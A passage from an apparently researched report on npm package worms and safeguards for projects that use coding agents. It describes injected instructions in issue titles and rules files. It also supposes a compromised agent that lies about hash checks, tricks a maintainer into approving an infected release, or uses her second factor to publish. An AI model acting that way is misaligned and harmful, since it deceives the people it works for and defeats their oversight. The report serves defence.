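The worm could spread without the AI injection. Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) describes spreading through stolen npm and GitHub credentials as one function and the AI injection as a separate module. Raj likewise calls the AI part an addition to the worm's copying. An assistant that followed the injected instructions might have found a publish token that the first stage had missed, but the worm's ordinary code could already search for tokens and use them.

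It is also unclear how far the worm spread. SC Media attributes the infected packages to two npm accounts, so the count of 19 is not evidence that the worm had reached another maintainer. Field Effect reports that npm and GitHub removed the packages after the disclosure.

### Telling a worm from an agent

In July 2026 the security company CrowdStrike published its own analysis of SANDWORM_MODE. According to Antipov's (2026) summary, *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* ("An attack that looks like an AI agent's ordinary work"), the worm's commands, network requests and use of repositories look much like those of a legitimate coding assistant. Development environments that use AI also leave fewer clues in their logs, which makes the worm harder to tell apart from an assistant.

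The argument is plausible because a program that reads settings files, contacts GitHub and runs unfamiliar commands on Maya's laptop would once have looked suspicious, but now may be a coding agent doing what she asked. However, the argument comes from a company that sells detection tools, and the published summaries do not report how often such tools confuse worms with agents.

The first Shai-Hulud worm already blended in with normal activity by using a legitimate program to find secrets and GitHub to store them. CyberScoop writes that SANDWORM_MODE's abilities are extensive but not especially unusual compared with those of the Shai-Hulud family.

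The resemblance probably hides theft better than it hides spreading. A package worm has to publish its copies on a public registry, where anyone can examine them, whatever program uploaded them. StepSecurity flagged the Cline release 14 minutes after publication without seeing what had happened inside Cline's CI. Unexpected releases would stand out less if agents also started to publish many legitimate ones.

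### Whether any worm has needed an agent to obey

There seems to be no documented case of a worm in the wild that needed a model to follow its instructions in order to publish its next copy. Agents have played smaller parts in several attacks:

| Attack | What a model had to do | How the attack published further copies |
|---|---|---|
| s1ngularity, August 2025 | Search for secrets | It did not |
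| Cline, February 2026 | Probably install a package named in an issue title | It did not |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Nothing, though an obedient assistant could find more secrets | Its own code could use stolen credentials |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Nothing, because agent hooks run without the model | Its own code used stolen tokens |

The closest exception is the rules file that some worms add for Cursor, which works only if the model follows it. But following it only starts the worm on another machine, where the worm publishes with its own code. The worm also has other ways to start.

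Attackers have had little reason to rely on a model for publishing, because code with a valid token publishes quickly and predictably, while a model might refuse, misinterpret the instruction or warn the user. Their reliance on code could change if fewer machines store tokens and more agents have permission to release software for their users. On a machine with such an agent but no stored token, a worm's easiest way to publish might be prompting the agent to do it.

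## Publishing safeguards for projects that use coding agents

A project can let a coding agent write and test code without letting it make a release public. In 2026, npm added most of the features this requires, but maintainers have to combine them with GitHub settings and choose carefully where they approve releases.

### A release process with an agent

Suppose Maya uses coding agents to answer issues and write changes for `tidy-dates`. She wants to be sure that no agent can publish a version by itself, even if it follows an injected instruction. She could set up her releases like this:

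1. **An agent reads issues and pull requests.** Its CI job has no publishing secrets, cannot change the code or start other workflows, and shares no cache with other jobs.
2. **An agent proposes a change.** It works on a separate branch, and the tests run in a job that cannot publish. A person reviews the change before merging it into `main`.
3. **CI builds the release.** Maya starts the release workflow from `main`. One job downloads the dependencies afresh, runs the tests and packs the files.
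4. **CI uploads the package for approval.** Another job, which installs nothing, gets an OIDC token and sends the package to npm's staging area.
5. **Maya approves the release.** She checks the package on a device that no agent can use and confirms with her second factor. Only then can other people install it.

### Isolating the agent from the release job

Removing publishing secrets from the agent's job is not enough if the agent can start another job that has them. Nakibly and Babo note that agents on GitHub commonly receive a GitHub token, and Isbarov and colleagues note that some agents can trigger further workflows. Projects should therefore limit the agent's token to reading code and posting comments.

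An attacker can also use the agent's output to attack another job. For example, if the release workflow inserts an agent's summary into a shell command, an attacker who controls the summary may be able to add commands of their own. The workflow should treat anything the agent writes as untrusted data.

Cline and TanStack both processed strangers' input in a separate job from their releases, but the jobs shared a cache. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* (Best, 2026) describes how `nuqs`, a JavaScript library with over 3 million downloads a week, changed its release process after the TanStack attack so that sensitive jobs no longer load anything from a cache. This makes releases slower, since CI has to download every dependency again.

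Best also stopped GitHub's tool for fetching code from saving the job's token on disk, where the agents in GitInject's tests had found it. The job that uploads to npm is separate from the one that writes the release notes, because only the upload needs an OIDC token.

Maya's process also builds the package in one job and uploads it in another, so code from her forty-three dependencies never runs in the job that can request an OIDC token. An infected dependency could still alter `tidy-dates` during the build, and the upload job would pass on the altered package, so the approval step has to catch the change.

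### Tying the publisher rule to a branch

To prevent releases from throwaway branches like those at Red Hat, Maya can tie her publishing rule to a GitHub environment. Arrange Act Assert explains that this takes a setting on each site:

- On npm, Maya adds the environment name `release` to her rule. npm then rejects any OIDC token that does not include this name.
- On GitHub, she creates an environment called `release` and allows only `main` to use it. GitHub then refuses the environment to jobs from other branches.

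If Maya changes only the npm setting, an attacker who can add a branch can write `release` into a workflow there and still publish.

She can also set the environment to require a reviewer's approval. This helps only if the reviewer uses a different account from the one that pushed the code and the attacker cannot turn the requirement off. In the June 2026 attacks, some stolen accounts had enough rights to remove branch protection. Arrange Act Assert therefore recommends keeping these settings under a separate administrator account that nobody uses for everyday development. This would also stop an agent on Maya's laptop from changing the settings with her everyday login.

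Since September 2026, maintainers have been able to give a package up to ten publishing rules, so Maya can use one workflow for normal releases and another for nightly test versions. But GitHub warns that a token has to match only one of the rules. If Maya's nightly rule has no environment and allows direct publishing, an attacker can use it to publish a normal release of `tidy-dates`, however strict her main rule is.

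### Staged publishing

Staged publishing separates uploading a version from making it public. A CI job sends the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced the feature for all users on 22 May, eleven days after the TanStack attack and ten days before the Red Hat one.

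Uploading to the queue does not require a second factor, so CI can still run unattended. The table shows what each kind of credential can do, based on npm's description of the `npm stage` command.

| Credential | Add a version to the queue | Publish directly | Approve a version in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that bypasses the second factor | Yes | Yes, unless the package refuses tokens | Only with the second factor |
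| Other publish token, or a login on a laptop | Yes | Only with the second factor | Only with the second factor |
| OIDC token from CI | Yes | Only if the publishing rule allows it | No |

A stage-only rule prevents CI from publishing directly. If attackers take over Maya's release job, they can add a version to the queue but cannot approve or publish it. Rules created since 3 September 2026 are stage-only unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing. Rules created before 20 May still allow direct publishing, so projects that adopted trusted publishing early have to change their settings to get this protection.

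Maya also has to set the package to disallow tokens. Otherwise, someone who steals a token that bypasses two-factor authentication can publish without going through the queue. npm warns in its instructions that staged publishing alone does not make an account more secure.

### Phasing out tokens that bypass the second factor

npm has been limiting stored tokens in stages. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), it revoked all tokens of an older type on 9 December 2025. Logins from a developer's machine now last two hours, and tokens that can publish expire after at most 90 days. The 90-day limit reduces the number of forgotten tokens, but it hardly slows a worm that can use a stolen token within minutes.

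The 2026 limits restrict what a thief can do with a token that still works. Since July, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication have been unable to change maintainers or trusted publishing rules, and they are due to lose direct publishing around January 2027. After that, GitHub will let them publish only by adding versions to the queue, but they will still be able to read private packages.

A worm with a stolen token could then upload infected versions but would need a maintainer to approve each one. Staging therefore multiplies R by the share of infected versions that maintainers approve. In the earlier example with an R of 3.6, the outbreak would die out if they approved fewer than about 28%.

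### The controls applied to five attacks

The next table gives estimates of what each control would have done if the affected projects had used it. These are judgements based on how the attacks worked, not test results. "Slowed" means the control would have closed one of the attacker's routes but left another open.

| Control | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | TanStack, May 2026 | Red Hat, June 2026 | ChainDrop, August 2026 | Cline, February 2026 |
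|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs for untrusted input and release | Slowed | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Missed |
| No shared cache | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Missed | Probably blocked |
| Publisher rule tied to a protected branch | Missed | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
| Trusted publishing, with tokens refused | Blocked | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Slowed |
| Stage-only rule, tokens refused, and approval on another device | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

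Separate CI jobs would have kept some publish tokens away from Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop, but both worms also stole tokens from laptops. TanStack and Cline already used separate jobs. The Cline entry for the cache is marked "probably" because nobody has confirmed how the thief got the token.

Refusing tokens would have stopped ChainDrop from republishing other companies' packages, because it spread through stolen npm tokens. But the first infected release of `keyv`, which came from the project's own trusted workflow, would still have gone out. At Cline, refusing tokens would have prevented the thief from keeping one for later use, but malicious code in the nightly job might still have published immediately, as malicious code did at TanStack.

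The last row assumes that the maintainer rejects the infected release. TanStack's maintainers would have had a good chance of noticing the attack, because the queue would have held 84 unexpected versions from a failed workflow run. The infected `keyv` release would have been harder to recognise because its source looked like an ordinary release commit. But someone had posted a warning before the release appeared, and a queue would have allowed time for the warning to reach the maintainer.

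### How many projects use these safeguards

Provenance roughly indicates how common trusted publishing is on npm. In samples of packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular packages but only 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The estimate is rough because a project can add provenance while publishing with a stored token, and trusted publishing from the CI service CircleCI does not produce provenance.

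Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* reports that 13 of the 27 most-downloaded npm packages use trusted publishing. However, its published list covers only 25 of them and marks nine as users. Even if the two missing packages also qualify under its method, the total is eleven. That method also looks for provenance. The Santos-Grueiro study is the better source.

More than 50,000 projects on the Python registry had trusted publishing in 2025, and more than 20% of the files uploaded that year came through it (PyPI, 2025).

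There seems to be no overall figure for adoption of staged publishing, but Commit has found individual packages that adopted it without an announcement. Santos-Grueiro also came across staged releases while testing pnpm's optional check for versions with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. The check now ranks a staged release above any other kind. If a project stages one version and then publishes the next directly from CI, users with this check turned on may be unable to install the newer version, which gives a project that tries staging a reason to keep using it.

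Low adoption limits the effect of these controls on worms. If R is 3.6, protected maintainers are as exposed as everyone else, and they never approve an infected release, more than 72% of maintainers would have to use staging and refuse tokens before R fell below 1. If the 51.4% of popular packages with provenance used both controls, and the same share of maintainers did, R would still be about 1.7. The controls still protect the projects that use them and the people who install their packages.

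### The burden on maintainers

Some developers maintain too many packages to release them by hand. *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions* describes a developer with more than 400 packages whose automatic releases stopped when npm revoked the old tokens. Socket called that revocation one of the most disruptive recent changes to npm.

Maintainers used to set up trusted publishing by filling in a form for each package. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) announced a command that can configure many packages at once. npm estimates that a maintainer can configure about 80 packages in five minutes after confirming once with a second factor, so 400 packages would take five confirmations and about 25 minutes.

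Approving releases takes ongoing effort. npm now lets maintainers approve up to 100 versions together on its website with a single second-factor check, if each version belongs to a different package. For a project with 400 packages, releasing all of them would take four approvals.

### Approval by habit

Approving releases in batches saves time but makes it easier to approve one without reviewing it. In the staging queue, two careless batch approvals could have released all 84 of TanStack's infected versions.

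npm sends an email when a version enters the queue, so Maya would learn of a release she had not started. Since September, npm has also blocked approval until its malware scan finishes. Best found that versions stay in the queue indefinitely, so she can take as long as she likes to decide.

A package's contents are harder to check, especially if a build tool has compressed the code into a form that is hard to read. For `nuqs`, Best rebuilds the package on another machine from the same commit and compares its hash with the one npm shows. If the hashes match, CI has not altered the package.

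Like the independent rebuilding that the SLSA project recommends, this would have exposed the code added at TanStack. But it would have missed the worm in `keyv`, which was in the source code and so would have been in both builds. It would also miss a backdoor that an agent writes and a reviewer accepts, or an infected dependency that both builds install. Maya therefore still needs someone to review changes before they reach `main`. An agent can help with the review, but GitInject's tests showed that an instruction file in a pull request can make an agent overlook a flaw.

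The comparison is also only as reliable as the machine that performs it. If Maya asks the agent on her laptop to rebuild the package and compare the hashes, a compromised agent could falsely report that they match.

### Dependence on a few CI providers

Trusted publishing on npm works with three CI services: GitHub Actions, GitLab and CircleCI. It requires jobs to run on the CI provider's machines, so companies that run CI on their own machines cannot use it. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) states that the three services cover a large majority of npm publishers, but this doesn't measure how many publishers use the feature.

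Projects without trusted publishing can still stage their releases with a token that does not bypass the second factor. Someone who steals that token can add releases to the queue but cannot publish them, so these projects still get the main benefit.

Trusted publishing moves responsibility for a project's safety to its CI provider. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the GitHub recommendations for npm maintainers* (2026) warns that this can give maintainers a false sense of security if they don't also secure access to their repositories. When designing the process for `nuqs`, Best assumed that an attacker might compromise GitHub itself. Staging helps if the attacker controls only GitHub's CI machines, but it helps less against a wider breach, because GitHub owns npm and so also runs the approval step. The independent rebuild does not have this weakness, as long as the source code is sound.

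### The case for publishing from a maintainer's machine

In *Publishing More Securely on npm* (late 2025), the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, advised small and critical projects to publish from a maintainer's own machine with a second authentication factor, then log out. The foundation argued that this involves fewer hidden steps than CI and publicly identifies who published each version. It did not yet recommend trusted publishing for important packages.

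npm has since answered several of its objections:

| Objection in late 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trusted publishing could not require a second factor | Staged publishing can |
| Maintainers had to set up each package separately | A command can configure many packages |
| Thieves could still publish with stored tokens | Maintainers can refuse tokens, and direct publishing with bypass tokens is due to end around January 2027 |
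| Someone who took over an account could change the settings | Still possible if the intruder can pass the second-factor check |
| Small mistakes in the settings could make a release fail | Still possible, because npm does not check a rule when the maintainer saves it |

Coding agents also weaken the case for local publishing. If Maya builds and publishes on her everyday laptop, her agent and dependencies run on the same machine. A worm there could not pass the second-factor check, but it could alter `tidy-dates` just before she publishes it. She would then confirm the infected release herself and have no separate build to compare it with.

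Publishing from a clean computer used for nothing else would avoid this problem and remains a reasonable choice for a small project. Projects that already release from CI can now use staging to get the human approval the foundation wanted while keeping automatic builds.

### If an agent can use the approver's device

Many agents can now operate a browser or a whole computer. If Maya approves releases on a computer that her agent controls, the second factor may no longer prove that she agreed to them. The remaining protection depends on the kind of second factor. The table is based on Datadog Security Labs' description of how each kind works.

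| Second factor | What an agent in control of the computer could do |
|---|---|
| Code from an app on the same computer | Read the code and enter it |
| Passkey in a password manager | Possibly use it without Maya, if the manager is unlocked |
| Fingerprint reader on the laptop | Ask for a fingerprint, but not supply one |
| Physical security key | Ask for a touch, but not supply one |

A fingerprint or a touch proves that a person is present, but not that the person knows what is being approved. The agent could show Maya version 1.3.0 in the browser while asking npm to approve an infected version, and she would touch the key for the wrong release. These methods resist phishing by working only with the real npm website, which does not help here because the agent would be using that website.

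An agent that can pass the second-factor check can skip the staging queue, because npm still lets a logged-in maintainer who passes that check publish directly, even if the package refuses tokens and its CI rule is stage-only. When maintainers set up many packages, npm also lets them skip further checks for five minutes. If Maya does this, an agent with access to her login could use that time to add publishing rules for an attacker's repository.

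Attackers have already taken over a maintainer's computer in this way, though without using an agent. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a newsletter post by a developer the same attackers targeted, describes the `axios` attack of March 2026. The attackers posed as a company and persuaded the maintainer to install malware, which gave them access to the maintainer's logged-in browser sessions.

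The malicious releases carried no provenance, although earlier releases of `axios` had, so a user who checked for it could have rejected them. This contradicts the newsletter's argument that provenance would have made them look genuine. Its point about logged-in sessions is stronger, because in the reconstructed attacks that Santos-Grueiro studied, refusing tokens would have stopped all 20 malicious releases published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 published from a maintainer's account.

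Adventures in Nodeland proposes that the most popular packages should need approval from two maintainers, but npm's staging queue requires only one. A team can approximate this by having one person approve the GitHub environment and another approve the staged version. This does not stop an attacker who controls a maintainer's npm account from publishing directly.

Someone who works alone can separate devices instead. GitHub recommends approving staged versions from a trusted device. Maya could use a phone or an old laptop that has no coding agent or development tools, with a passkey that does not sync to her main computer. She would also stay logged out of npm on the main computer. A worm or a misled agent there could still propose bad code, but it would have neither her npm login nor the second factor it needs to publish.
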